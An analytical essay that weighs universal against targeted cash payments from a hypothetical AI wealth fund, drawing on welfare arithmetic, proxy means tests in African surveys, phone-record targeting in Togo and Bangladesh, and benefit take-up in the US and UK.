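Some of the simulation's assumptions favour targeting. It uses a single survey, but people move in and out of poverty in the years between censuses, so a real programme would make more mistakes. It also holds the budget fixed, although voters might agree to spend more on a programme that pays them too. The analysis is meant for developing countries, not for places like the United States, where the government can see most people's incomes.

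A universal payment in Indonesia would also have been small, at $33 a year for each household, and would barely have changed how anyone lived. Payments from an AI fund might be equally small or many times larger.

### Ten people and a growing fund

Suppose two people consume $400 a year each and eight consume $2,000. A fund can pay all ten equally, or it can use a test to choose two recipients. The test picks one of the poor people and one of the better-off, so its exclusion error is 50%.

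With $100 to share, equal payments are $10 each. Measured by the logarithm of income, a poor person gains ln(410/400), or 0.0247, and a better-off person gains ln(2,010/2,000), or 0.0050. The total gain for two poor people and eight better-off people is 0.089. If the test instead chooses one poor and one better-off recipient, each gets $50. The poor recipient gains ln(450/400), or 0.118, and the better-off recipient gains 0.025, for a total of 0.142. Equal payments would need a budget of about $160 to match the flawed test.

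With $100,000, the result reverses. Equal payments of $10,000 add 20.9, while two payments of $50,000 add only 8.1.

| Fund | Equal payments | Two payments, one to the wrong person | Two payments, no mistake | Best possible division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.089 | 0.142 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| $1,000 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| $10,000 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| $100,000 | 20.9 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 20.9 |

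Equal payments produce a larger total gain than the flawed test once the fund reaches about $2,450, or $245 per person. At about $7,600, they overtake even a perfect choice of two recipients. A payer who knew everyone's consumption could do better than either plan by raising the two poor people to $2,000 and then giving everyone the same amount. But with a $100,000 fund, this would increase the total gain over equal payments by less than 0.1%, because the $1,600 gap between the two poor people and the others is small compared with the $10,000 each person would receive.

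When payments are small, the total gain is roughly the amount paid out multiplied by the recipients' average value of 1/*c*, where *c* is a recipient's consumption. That average is 0.0009 for all ten people and 0.0015 for the two the test picked. Giving a small sum to the people a test picks therefore produces a larger gain than dividing it equally among everyone, if the test finds poor people more often than chance would.

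As the fund grows, the best coverage widens until it includes everyone. When payments are large, the first few thousand dollars provide most of the benefit, so it is wasteful to give one person more while another gets nothing. Suppose a fund pays *n* people equally and adds one more. Everyone else's payment falls by a fraction 1/(*n* + 1). Under the logarithmic model, their combined loss is at most *n* × ln((*n* + 1)/*n*), which is always less than 1. The newcomer gains more than 1 if her payment is over about 1.7 times what she already lives on. Including her therefore always raises the total benefit once payments are that large, and often does so when they are much smaller.

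In the example, more concern for the poorest makes this switch come sooner. With Hanna and Olken's ρ of 3, equal payments overtake the flawed test at about $1,200, half the earlier figure. This happens because extra money quickly loses its value for a poor person who gets a large payment, while a poor person the test missed still lives on $400.

### Evidence from household surveys

The example with ten invented people shows only that a switch can happen. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) looked for one in a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. They used the same kind of welfare function as Hanna and Olken, with the same ρ of 3, and let a planner choose both how many households to pay and how much to give each. At low budgets, the best plan was to make larger payments to fewer households. As the budget grew, the best plan jumped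 at one point to smaller payments for a much broader share of the population.

The jump depended on the assumption that the planner had information on only 20% of households. When the planner could also pay for more surveys, the jump disappeared, and coverage and payments rose together more smoothly. A fund may not know in advance which pattern it will follow. It can probably expect to cover more households as it grows, but it can't count on doing so at any particular size.

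The best use of a small fund also depends on how its managers define success. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues first counted how many poor households received $100, adjusted for local prices. On that measure, the planner should expand surveys and coverage together from the start. Under the welfare function, which gives more credit for reaching the very poorest, much of the first money should go to surveys, at about $13 per household. A manager who reports the number of poor people reached would therefore have a reason to spread a small fund too thinly.

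Uncertainty about who is poor is itself a reason to spread money more widely. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) begins with a payer who knows everyone's income and wants to shrink the largest gaps below the poverty line. The payer should raise the poorest household's income to that of the next poorest, then raise both together, and so on until the money runs out. The number of recipients grows with the budget, as in the ten-person example.

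In practice, payments have to be based on predictions of household income, and extremely low predictions are often too low. Yamin therefore adjusts each prediction for its reliability and for how incomes are spread across households before dividing the money. In simulations using surveys from nine African countries, this method reached about 1.8 times as many poor people on the same budget as treating the predictions as exact. It also achieved the same average reduction in the poverty gap with 6.7% less money, but only about a quarter of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge. Yamin's measure also penalises payments that lift people above the poverty line, so paying everyone could never score best.

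### Dividing $350 billion

Estimates from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office imply a payout of $350 billion a year. The table compares that with the smaller payout that shares would provide at their usual cash yield, with the K-Bonus that Kim Min-seok proposed in South Korea, and with a $1 billion global fund.

| Money for one year | Population | Equal payment | Payment if only the poorest fifth get it |
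|---|---|---|---|
| $350 billion | United States | $1,030 | $5,100 |
| $35 billion (0.5% cash yield) | United States | $100 | $510 |
| 7.8 trillion won ($5.9 billion) | South Korea | $114 | $570 |
| $350 billion | World | $42 | $210 |
| $1 billion | World | 12 cents | 60 cents |

$350 billion is small next to American incomes. Suppose the poorest fifth of Americans live on $20,000 a year each and everyone else lives on $60,000. Dividing the money equally would raise the first group's consumption by about 5% and the second group's by less than 2%. In the logarithmic model, paying only the poorest fifth would do about twice as much good as paying everyone. A moderately inaccurate test of who is poor would reduce that advantage but not eliminate it.

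For equal payments to do more good, the fund would have to be much larger. In the ten-person example, they did more good than the flawed test once they reached about 15% of average consumption. Americans each consume roughly $60,000 a year, so 15% would be about $9,000 per person, or $3 trillion a year. At a 5% payout, that requires a fund of about $60 trillion, between eight and nine times the size of the fund Sanders proposes. This estimate is very rough. Americans' consumption is less unequal than in the example, which would lower the estimate, but tax records should also make an American test more accurate, which would raise it.

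A flat $5,100 for the poorest fifth isn't the best way to concentrate the money either, because people just below the cut-off would end up with more than people just above it. Yamin's principle implies giving the most to people with the least and tapering the payments towards the cut-off, which would avoid this.

The choice of country matters far more than the choice of design. Brookings counts about 800 million people in extreme poverty in 2025, and $350 billion would give each of them about $440 a year. If they live on around $300 a year at market exchange rates, that would more than double their consumption. With the same assumptions about American incomes, the total gain in logarithms comes to about:

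- 8 million if every American gets $1,030
- 16 million if the poorest fifth of Americans get $5,100 each
- 720 million if the world's extremely poor people get $440 each

Nobody could find exactly those 800 million people. But even if half of the payments went to the wrong people, and those people gained nothing, the total gain would still be about 45 times as large as from equal payments in the United States. Paying everyone in the world $42 would do much less good than concentrating the money on the poorest, but the gain to the extremely poor alone would be about 100 million, 13 times the American total. For someone who cares only about welfare, whether to include people in other countries matters far more than whether to means-test the payments.

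This comparison does not settle what Congress should do, because many people think a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, and Sanders's bill would take shares in American companies through American law. But to prefer the equal American payment, someone would have to value a gain to an American about 90 times as much as the same gain to an extremely poor person abroad.

### Starting with the poorest communities

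An international fund would probably begin with much less than $350 billion. Brookings proposes that a few wealthy donors spend about $1 billion a year, preferably for five years, on a test of cash payments across one country. Its illustration implies 5 to 10 million recipients, who would each get $500 to $1,000 over the whole period. The same budget would give everyone on Earth 12 cents a year, which is less than it would cost to send in most places, so a fund of that size has to concentrate its money.

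Yelizarova imagines such a fund growing into "a rising global income floor", beginning with the poorest communities. A floor that rises is almost exactly what Yamin's payer would build. Suppose there are three communities of 1,000 people, who live on $300, $400 and $600 a year each:

| Fund | Payment per person, poorest community | Middle community | Best-off community | Gain from equal payments, as a share of the best possible |
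|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 | $0 | $0 | 83% |
| $500,000 | $300 | $200 | $0 | 94% |
| $5 million | $1,800 | $1,700 | $1,500 | 99.9% |

The first $100,000 raises the poorest community to $400, the level of the next poorest. Both then rise together to $600 before the third gets anything. By the time the fund reaches $5 million, paying everyone $1,667 is almost as good as the exact division, so the fund could stop comparing incomes and pay an equal dividend. This gives the fund a reason to start with the poorest without committing it to permanent targeting.

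The fund should raise payments in the communities it already serves until their people live about as well as those in the next community on the list, and then include that community. Managers would be tempted to add communities too early, because paying people in many countries looks better than making large payments in a few villages. They could also wait too long if existing recipients resisted sharing the money.

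*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* found that targeting saved very little in some of the poorest countries, so a fund serving a very poor community could pay everyone. As the fund expanded into countries where poor people are a small minority, universal payments would become much more expensive relative to targeted ones. The fund would then need to test who is poor or accept that most of its money would go to people who aren't.

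The study also shows that targeting becomes less selective as the budget grows. In Togo, a modest programme can direct at least 80% of its money towards closing the gap below the poverty line. A programme there large enough to cut extreme poverty to 1% would exclude only the households that its formula can reliably place above the line. Eliminating extreme poverty would take something close to a universal income, because no formula finds every poor family. Under the World Bank's newer poverty line of $3.00 a day, cutting extreme poverty to 1% in each of the 34 countries would cost $347 billion a year. That is 64% more than under the older line and almost all of Sanders's payout.

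Foreign money on that scale could also push up a country's exchange rate and hurt its exporters. To reach the 1% target under the older line, the average country in the study would need payments worth 16% of its GDP, more than twice the foreign aid it receives now. In Kenya, cash equal to about 15% of local GDP caused very little inflation, and *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* cites an estimate that each dollar transferred expanded village economies by $2.50. But villages can buy goods from the rest of the country, and Brookings acknowledges that nobody has tested exchange-rate effects at national scale. If prices did rise, people who received no payments would be worse off, which is another reason to pay everyone in places where the fund spends heavily.

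Yelizarova suggests that AI might make goods so cheap that even modest payments would buy a lot. That would help recipients, but it would not change how widely to spread the money. If all prices halved while people's incomes and the payments stayed the same in dollars, both would buy twice as much, and a payment that was 10% of someone's income would still be 10%. Lost wages would change the answer, because if AI put the eight better-off people in the example out of work and they too had to live on $400, all ten would be equally poor and there would be no better-off people to exclude.

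The remaining difficulty is how long the widening would take. Paying everyone in the world $1,000 a year would cost $8.3 trillion, about 7.5% of global GDP in 2024. At a 5% payout, that needs a fund of $166 trillion, nearly 24 times the size of Sanders's. Until the fund neared that size, a floor would pay nothing to most of the people who, on Yelizarova's own argument, have a legitimate share in what AI produces. The fund's managers could not tell a factory worker in Brazil when her payments would start, because the fund's growth would depend on the profits of AI companies.

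## How targeted programmes misjudge who is poor

The formula in the invented village admitted 12 of the 20 poorest households. Real formulas often do worse. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016), in *A Poor Means Test?*, tested the standard kind on household surveys from nine African countries and found that it identified only about half of the poorest fifth of the population. An international fund for AI wealth would face the same problem in most places where it is likely to start, because few people there file tax returns or get payslips.

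### From a survey to a score

Governments that can't check incomes often use a proxy means test, which they build in four steps:

1. Interviewers visit a few thousand households that represent the country and ask what they eat, buy and grow, which gives each household's consumption. They also note traits that an official could check, such as the roof, the toilet, the cooking fuel, the number of children and the schooling of the head of the household.
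2. Statisticians run a regression, which finds the weights on those traits that best predict consumption in the survey.
3. Officials record the same traits for every household that might qualify and add up the weights. The total is the household's score, a prediction of what it consumes.
4. The programme pays households whose scores fall below a cut-off.

The regression usually predicts the logarithm of consumption, so each trait multiplies the prediction. Suppose a formula starts at $400 a year per person and multiplies that by 1.25 for a metal roof, 1.4 for a motorbike, and 0.9 for each child after the second. A family with a metal roof, a motorbike and four children scores 400 × 1.25 × 1.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or $567. If the cut-off is $500, the family gets nothing. If the harvest then fails and the family's consumption falls to $300 a person, its score stays at $567 unless it sells the motorbike.

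Test designers prefer traits that are hard to fake, so *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* leaves out reported income, food shortages and fertiliser use, although some real tests include them. It also leaves out ethnicity, religion and caste because of ethical and political objections. Some governments keep the weights secret so that applicants can't game them, but then nobody can explain to a family why its neighbours qualified and it didn't.

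### Why the poorest score too high

Suppose three families have the same roof, toilet and number of children, but consume $300, $500 and $700 a person. The formula gives all three the same score of about $470, their average on a logarithmic scale. With a cut-off of $400, the programme pays none of them, though the family consuming $300 is poor. Such errors are common because the poorest people are disproportionately those who consume less than their traits predict, perhaps owing to illness, debt or a lost job.

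The size of the mistake depends on R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the traits explain. If log consumption and the scores roughly follow bell curves, a poor household's score is on average only R² times as far below the mean as its true log consumption. Suppose R² is 0.53 and mean log consumption corresponds to $1,000. A family consuming $300 is 1.20 log units below the mean, so its score would typically be 0.64 units below. That corresponds to about $530, roughly three-quarters more than the family actually consumes.

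Brown and colleagues found an average R² of 0.53, ranging from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.64 in Burkina Faso. For the poorest fifth of people, predicted consumption was 50% to 100% above actual consumption. The formula also underestimates the consumption of the rich, but that matters less because their scores usually stay well above the cut-off.

### Error rates in nine African countries

Brown and colleagues used surveys from 2009 to 2014 and defined the poor as the poorest fifth of each country's people. They tested a line cut-off, where the programme pays everyone whose predicted consumption is below the line that separates the poorest fifth from the rest. They also tested a quota, where it pays the 20% of people with the lowest predicted consumption, so the inclusion and exclusion errors are equal. They repeated the exercise with the poorest 40%.

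| Country | Line cut-off: inclusion error | Line cut-off: exclusion error | Quota of 20%: both errors | Quota of 40%: both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 40% | 75% | 52% | 33% |
| Ethiopia | 52% | 95% | 62% | 41% |
| Ghana | 35% | 63% | 43% | 29% |
| Malawi | 43% | 88% | 55% | 37% |
| Mali | 100% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Niger | 54% | 88% | 58% | 36% |
| Nigeria | 33% | 55% | 39% | 24% |
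| Tanzania | 40% | 82% | 51% | 31% |
| Uganda | 36% | 66% | 46% | 34% |
| **Average** | **48%** | **81%** | **51%** | **32%** |

If everyone received a payment, 80% of recipients would not be poor. The test cuts this inclusion error by nearly half, but it misses four-fifths of the poor when the cut-off is set at the poverty line. It scores poor people too high, so it classes only about 8% of people as poor when the true figure is 20%. In Mali, the only household it classed as poor was not poor.

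A variant that fits the regression to households near the poverty line, instead of to the average household, missed only 19% of the poor, and Brown and colleagues judged it the best method. But its inclusion error was 62%, and under a 20% quota it made as many mistakes as the standard formula. Nearly all of its advantage came from paying more people, as when the village council raised its cut-off. Using almost twice as many traits helped a little more, reducing the error under the 20% quota from 51% to 46%.

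Making fewer targeting mistakes doesn't necessarily reduce poverty much, so Brown and colleagues also simulated payments. They gave each method a budget that would have ended poverty if officials had known exactly how much each household needed. The last column below is calculated from their estimates of the total shortfall below the poverty line.

| Who gets the money | Poverty rate afterwards | Share of the shortfall closed |
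|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 17.1% | 20% |
| Children under 14, up to three per household | 17.0% | 22% |
| People who pass the standard formula | 16.3% | 27% |
| People who pass the formula with more traits | 15.4% | 35% |

No method cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. In three of the nine countries (Ethiopia, Malawi and Mali), paying everyone reduced the rate more than the standard formula did. On average, a payment for children, which needs only proof of age, reduced it almost as much as the formula did.

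The poverty rate counts only people who cross the line, so it doesn't register a family that rises from far below the line to just below it. Critics of targeting often cite the small differences in this rate, but with the same money, the standard formula reduced the shortfall by about a third more than universal payment did. The three-quarters figure is also specific to a small budget. The formula in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* had a budget about four times as large relative to the shortfall, varied its payments by household, and cut extreme poverty to 1%.

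Neither calculation accounts for poverty inside households. Brown and colleagues report in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children in 30 African countries live outside the poorest fifth of households. Even a test that perfectly identified the poorest fifth would therefore miss most of them. Some share a home with a man who is not underweight. Others live in places where rich and poor families face the same diseases.

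### What happens when the scores are old

Brown and colleagues also tested how quickly scores go out of date, using five countries where interviewers had visited the same households twice, one or two years apart. They scored households using data from the earlier visit and compared the scores with consumption at the later one. Under the 20% quota, the error was 5 to 12 percentage points higher in each country than with a current survey. The largest increase was in Uganda, from 46% to 58% after one year.

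In those five countries, the standard formula brought the poverty rate down from 20% to 16.1% when the data were current, but only to 18.9% when the scores were old. A payment for children, which relies on birth records that stay accurate even when a harvest fails, brought it down to 16.8%, so it reduced poverty more than the formula did with old scores.

Real scores are often much older. Across 59 countries, one widely used poverty scorecard was released an average of 3.9 years after the survey it was based on. In Development Pathways' *Poxy Means Testing* (2017), the consultant Nicholas Freeland writes that most programmes rerun their test only every five to ten years. He says the delay raises the share of poor people missed from 81% to 90%, but he compares an average for nine countries with an average for five. Comparisons within each country are fairer, and they show a smaller but still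 serious loss of accuracy.

### How to count the errors of real programmes

Simulations leave out officials who make mistakes, take bribes or follow a minister's wishes. In 2004 David Coady, Margaret Grosh and John Hoddinott reviewed 122 targeted programmes in 48 countries. The median programme gave its target group 25% more than an equal division would have. If the target group was the poorest 40% of people, for example, that group would have received 50% of the money. But about a quarter of the programmes gave the poor less than an equal division would have.

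Stephen Kidd and Diloá Athias of Development Pathways, a consultancy that favours universal benefits, audited 42 programmes and registries in 23 low- and middle-income countries for *Hit and Miss* (2019). Most of the poverty-targeted programmes missed more than half of their intended recipients, while universal programmes for groups such as the elderly missed far fewer.

The World Bank, which has promoted proxy means tests for years, responded to such criticism with a book, *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022). The book argues that new technology could make targeting much more accurate, though "better data may matter more than greater sophistication in data use". It also disputes how critics count errors and devotes a chapter to measurement.

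The counting matters because, as in the village, a programme that pays too few people misses many of the poor however good its test is. This applies to the 81% that Freeland quotes. The line cut-off admitted only 8% of people, so even a perfect test that admitted the same number would have missed 60% of the poorest fifth. The formula was still at fault, because its inflated scores caused the low coverage. But if a real programme's coverage was low because it ran out of money, it would be a mistake to blame the test.

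Measured exclusion error also depends on whom a programme is meant to reach. A pension for everyone over 65 has almost no exclusion error if it is meant for old people, but it misses most of the poor, who are younger. An audit that judges the pension by how well it reaches old people, and a poverty programme by how well it reaches the poor, will therefore favour the pension. Whether a programme misses a poor family because of its budget or its formula, the family still goes without the money.

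Survey data also contain errors. A household that forgot to report some of its spending may look like a poor family wrongly rejected, even though the test was right to reject it. When Brown and colleagues averaged consumption over two visits to check for this, the error under the 20% quota fell in two countries and rose in three. Survey mistakes therefore probably account for only a small part of the measured targeting error.

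Even specialists confuse the share of non-poor people whom a test classes as poor with the share of people classed as poor who are not. Brown and colleagues write in *Finance & Development* that the test counts 40% of non-poor households as poor, which can't be right when it classes only 8% of people as poor. In their original paper, 48% of the people classed as poor are not poor. These people make up about 5% of all non-poor people.

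The argument has become bitter. Freeland compared the proxy means test to a justice system that acquits nine out of ten criminals, and Development Pathways' *Book Review* (2022) treated the World Bank's book as dystopian science fiction.

### Letting neighbours choose

Villagers usually know who has fallen ill or lost a job, which a formula can't detect. Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and Julia Tobias tested whether that knowledge helps by randomly assigning 640 Indonesian villages to one of three methods for choosing who would receive a small one-off payment. Some villages used a proxy means test, some had residents meet and rank every household from richest to poorest, and the rest did the ranking first and then the test.

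*Targeting the Poor* (2012) reports that the formula identified people with low consumption somewhat better than the meetings did, though the difference was too small to change poverty much under a typical programme. Village leaders did not seem to have steered the money to their relatives, but the payment was worth only about $3, and a larger one might have tempted them to. Residents' idea of poverty included more than current consumption, and they were more satisfied with the result in villages that held meetings.

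*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from an experiment in southern Bangladesh. Groups of 12 to 25 residents in 180 neighbourhoods chose the households they considered the poorest 20%. They identified fewer of the households with the lowest consumption than a formula did, but they were more likely to choose widows and widowers. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the payment, because a widow who spends as much as her neighbours may still have no one to help her if her money runs out.

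People may also resent a selection they don't understand. When researchers in Nicaragua asked residents why a cash programme had chosen only some households, the explanations ranged from a lottery to divine intervention. One resident quoted the Bible's line that many are called but few are chosen. Brown and colleagues find the comparison understandable, since two families with the same consumption can get very different scores.

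In Indonesia the resentment did wider damage. Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah (2014) studied a large national cash payment that began in 2005. They found that payments to the wrong households were associated with more crime, less participation in community groups and greater distrust of local officials. Places that selected households badly may have had other problems too, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Error rates don't measure this harm, which affects everyone in the village, including people who were paid correctly.

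### Choosing people by their phone records

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency money to poor people during the pandemic but had no up-to-date register of them. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues helped it use satellite images to choose the poorest districts and phone records to choose people within them. The scheme, called Novissi, paid about 140,000 people in rural areas through their phones.

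The method resembles a proxy means test, but is based on phone use instead of roofs and motorbikes. Researchers survey some phone owners about their consumption and train a machine-learning model to predict it from their call records. These records include details such as the time and length of each call, the number of people someone contacts, top-ups, and the masts the phone connects to, but not the conversations themselves.

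In *Nature* (2022), Aiken and her colleagues estimated that selecting people by their phone records missed 4–21% fewer poor people than the geographical rules Togo's government had considered, but 9–35% more than selecting from a full national register would have. Togo had no such register, so phone records were probably the best choice available in an emergency.

The Bangladesh experiment compared the methods directly. The charity GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households, aiming to reach the poorest 21%. Researchers had phone records from all four mobile operators and calculated 1,578 statistics from them. The proxy means test was the most accurate method, followed by phone records and then community meetings. Figures from a talk on the study by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues imply that the proxy means test found about 50% of the target group and phone records about 32%,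 compared with 21% for random selection.

Phone records can still do more good if surveys would take a large share of the budget. Surveying a household for a proxy means test typically costs about $4. At that price, and with the accuracy phone records had in Bangladesh, they did more good than surveys when a programme had less than $15 for each household it screened. In Togo, where the phone model was more accurate, the threshold was $51. A global fund with $1 billion a year that screened 50 million households would have $20 for each, so the better method would depend on how well phone use predicted poverty in each country. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

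### How much better prediction can get

Phone records predict some kinds of poverty much better than others. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared four countries using the correlation between predicted and surveyed values, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What the model predicts | Correlation across the four countries |
|---|---|
| Household assets | 0.20 to 0.59 |
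| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so even in the best result, the models explain under 30% of the variation in consumption. The standard formula explained an average of 53% in Brown and colleagues' surveys. The models could not predict income and could barely predict food security, the things most likely to change when someone loses a job. GiveDirectly suggests that a drop in top-ups or calls could show that a family is in trouble after a disaster. That may be possible, but the study could not test it because it compared people at only one point in time.

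The formula's accuracy is limited mainly by how well the traits predict poverty, and more sophisticated methods have added little when using the same information. In simulations for the nine countries that Brown and colleagues studied, Yamin compared ordinary regression with XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method. XGBoost explained more of the variation in four countries and less in five, and it ranked households slightly worse in all nine.

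New information can help more when it supplements a survey than when it replaces one. A 2026 review, *Poverty Mapping*, describes a study in Afghanistan that used phone data to find households eligible for an anti-poverty programme. A model that combined phone and survey data had a 78% chance of ranking a random eligible household as poorer than a random ineligible one, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* found that in Togo, reducing extreme poverty to 1% cost 6% less when satellite images were added to survey traits. Using satellite images alone cost 24% less than equal payments to everyone, but 18% more than using survey traits alone.

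In Bangladesh, adding phone data barely improved the proxy means test. So programmes that had no household data have come closer to identifying the poor perfectly, while those that already ran good surveys have hardly improved.

### Data and consent

A phone model has to be trained on survey data. In the four-country comparison, accuracy rose quickly until about 1,000 or 2,000 people had been surveyed and kept improving slowly beyond 4,000. A model trained in one country does not work in another, presumably because calling habits and prices differ, so each country needs its own survey.

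Targeting by phone data also needs the operators' records. In Bangladesh the telecoms regulator gave permission, surveyed households gave informed consent, and the researchers removed phone numbers before the analysis. GiveDirectly reports that the permission covered only that pilot and that the operators, who worked for free, took longer than expected to supply the data. A World Bank blog post on *Revisiting Targeting* calls for strong rules on privacy and data sharing in all such programmes.

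Consent is harder to obtain from a whole country than from 5,000 surveyed households. A programme that pays people according to their scores must at some point link each score back to a person, and to find the poor it must also score many people who will never receive anything. Anyone who refuses to share their records gets no score and, unless there is another way to qualify, no money, so a hungry person can hardly refuse freely.

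Households without phones have no records to share. They made up 4% of households in the Bangladesh study area, and the programme could not pay them. GiveDirectly says phone ownership is lowest among women, people with disabilities and the very poorest, so the 4% probably includes many of the people in greatest need.

### What a global fund could do without income records

An international fund would choose poor places more reliably than poor people within them. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, estimates from phone models correlated with household assets at 0.44 to 0.60 nationwide, but only 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people. Aiken and colleagues note that satellite maps have the same weakness, because much of their accuracy comes from distinguishing towns from villages. If the fund began with the poorest communities, as Yelizarova suggests, it would be trying to rank neighbours who live in much the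 same way, which is the task the models do worst.

There is less reason to target payments where most people are poor. Suppose 70% of the people in a district are poor, and a formula selects 70% of the population, but a fifth of those it selects are not poor. The share of the money that reaches the poor rises from 70% under equal payments to 80%, but one poor person in five gets nothing. In a country where 10% of people are poor, a formula that selects 10% of the population raises the poor's share from 10% to 50%, even if half the people it selects are not poor.

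In that country, half of the poor would get nothing, and some of them would be poorer than people who were paid. The fund could reduce the harm by setting a generous cut-off, rescoring households every year or two, and letting communities add a few people the formula missed. Adding a small equal payment for everyone would also help the families the formula rejected, but only once the fund was much larger. Until then, the fund would do better to pay everyone in a few very poor districts than to search for poor people in richer ones.

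## Why eligible people go unpaid

Three of the poorest households in the invented village passed the test but got nothing because they never collected the money. Better data on roofs or phone calls would not have helped them. This problem, low take-up, can also occur with a payment that has no test.

Losses from a faulty test and from low take-up multiply. If a test admits a share *s* of the people a programme is meant for, and a share *u* of those admitted collect the money, the programme reaches *s* × *u* of its target. In the village that was 60% × 75%, or 45%. With the same take-up, a proxy means test that finds only half of the poor would reach 37.5% of them.

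Some people also claim but get less than they could, usually because they have not told officials about something that would raise their payment. *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system*, from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), counts them separately, and the take-up rates below exclude them.

### Take-up in American and British programmes

| Programme | Who qualifies | Take-up | Period |
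|---|---|---|---|
| UK Pension Credit | Pensioners with low incomes | 62% | 2023–24 |
| US Earned Income Tax Credit | Workers with low pay | 78% | 2022 tax year |
| UK Housing Benefit for pensioners | Pensioners with low incomes who rent | 85% | 2023–24 |
| UK Child Benefit | Families with children, with a tax charge on high earners | 87% | 2025 |
| US food assistance (SNAP) | Households with low incomes | 88% | 2022 fiscal year |
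| UK Child Benefit before the charge | Families with children | 97% | 2012 |

The tax credit figure comes from the IRS's *EITC participation rates by state*, the SNAP figure from the US Department of Agriculture, and the two pensioner figures from official estimates in Age UK's *Can combining Pension Credit and Housing Benefit help tackle pensioner poverty?*. Ordinary state pensions have higher take-up than any of the means-tested programmes. The US Social Security Administration has estimated that about 97% of Americans aged 60 to 89 receive its benefits or will, and most of the others did not work long enough to qualify. People claim a pension once, at a well-known age, and their employers have already reported their earnings.

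Take-up is lower elsewhere. *Unclaimed Support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 20 rich countries in which fewer than a fifth of programmes had take-up above 80%, and almost a quarter had take-up of 40% or less.

All these rates are estimates, because governments know how many people they pay but have to work out from surveys how many qualify. DWP publishes no rate for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Popova and colleagues estimate a combined rate of about 60% in 2023 for Universal Credit and the older benefits it is replacing. That may be too low, since the same method gives 40–50% for Pension Credit, well below the official figure.

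More than nine in ten of the eligible people who missed the American tax credit for 2022 had probably not filed a tax return. Workers have to file one to get the credit, but people with very low earnings otherwise don't have to file. The IRS counts 22 million claimants for 2022. If they were 78% of everyone eligible, about 6 million people missed the credit (somewhat fewer, in fact, because some claimants were not entitled to it). Only 470,000 people who did file a return missed some or all of it.

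In Britain, 820,000 eligible pensioner households did not receive Pension Credit in 2023–24, and each missed about £2,600 a year on average. The Work and Pensions Committee notes that take-up has stayed at around two-thirds for about ten years. It rose a little in 2024, when the government restricted the Winter Fuel Payment to pensioners on means-tested benefits. According to Age UK, officials awarded Pension Credit to 60,000 more people between July 2024 and May 2025 than in the same months a year earlier, a rise of 57%. The risk of losing a few hundred pounds, and the publicity about it, had prompted people to claim a benefit worth thousands. But the increase was small compared with the 820,000 households that had missed out, and the effect faded. Flanagan reports in *Pension credit claims fall* that applications fell by 36% in the year to February 2026.

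### Hurdles as a filter

Low take-up is not always a failure. In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a government could make applying for benefits troublesome to deter better-off people. Suppose anyone can have $100 by queuing for five hours. Someone who earns $30 an hour would lose $150 in wages, so they stay at work, while someone who earns $10 an hour would lose only $50, so they join the queue. The money goes to the person who needs it more, without any official checking incomes. The queue wastes $50 of work, but Nichols and Zeckhauser thought better targeting could be worth more than that.

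Whether the argument holds depends on the kind of hurdle. Suppose the government replaces the queue with a complicated form that takes the higher earner one hour and the lower earner 12. The form costs the higher earner $30 and the lower earner $120, so only the higher earner applies. More generally, Deshpande and Li prove in *Who Is Screened Out?* that the model behind the 1982 argument gives the opposite result if applying is harder for people with less ability.

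Mass unemployment would make even a queue worse at screening out people who need the money less. A lawyer and a warehouse worker who have both lost their jobs to AI would give up equally little by waiting in line for a morning, and the lawyer would probably find the paperwork easier.

### Making it easier or harder to apply

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, tested what happens when applying gets easier. They took 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but had not enrolled, and divided them at random into three groups. One group heard nothing. Another got a letter explaining that they probably qualified and how to apply. The third got the letter and an offer of phone help with the form and documents.

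Nine months later, 6% of the people who had heard nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who were also offered help. Even among those offered help, 82% had not enrolled, though some of them may not have qualified.

People who enrolled because of the letter or the help were less sick than those who enrolled unprompted. They were also entitled to lower benefits, which means they were less poor, since SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes. This seems to support Nichols and Zeckhauser, because the hurdles had mostly put off the less needy. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo consider it also consistent with needier people having more trouble making the choice that would be best for them. In that case, a letter mainly persuades people who were already close to applying, and some of the neediest still don't apply.

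The US Social Security Administration has closed many of the local offices where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost one later. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%.

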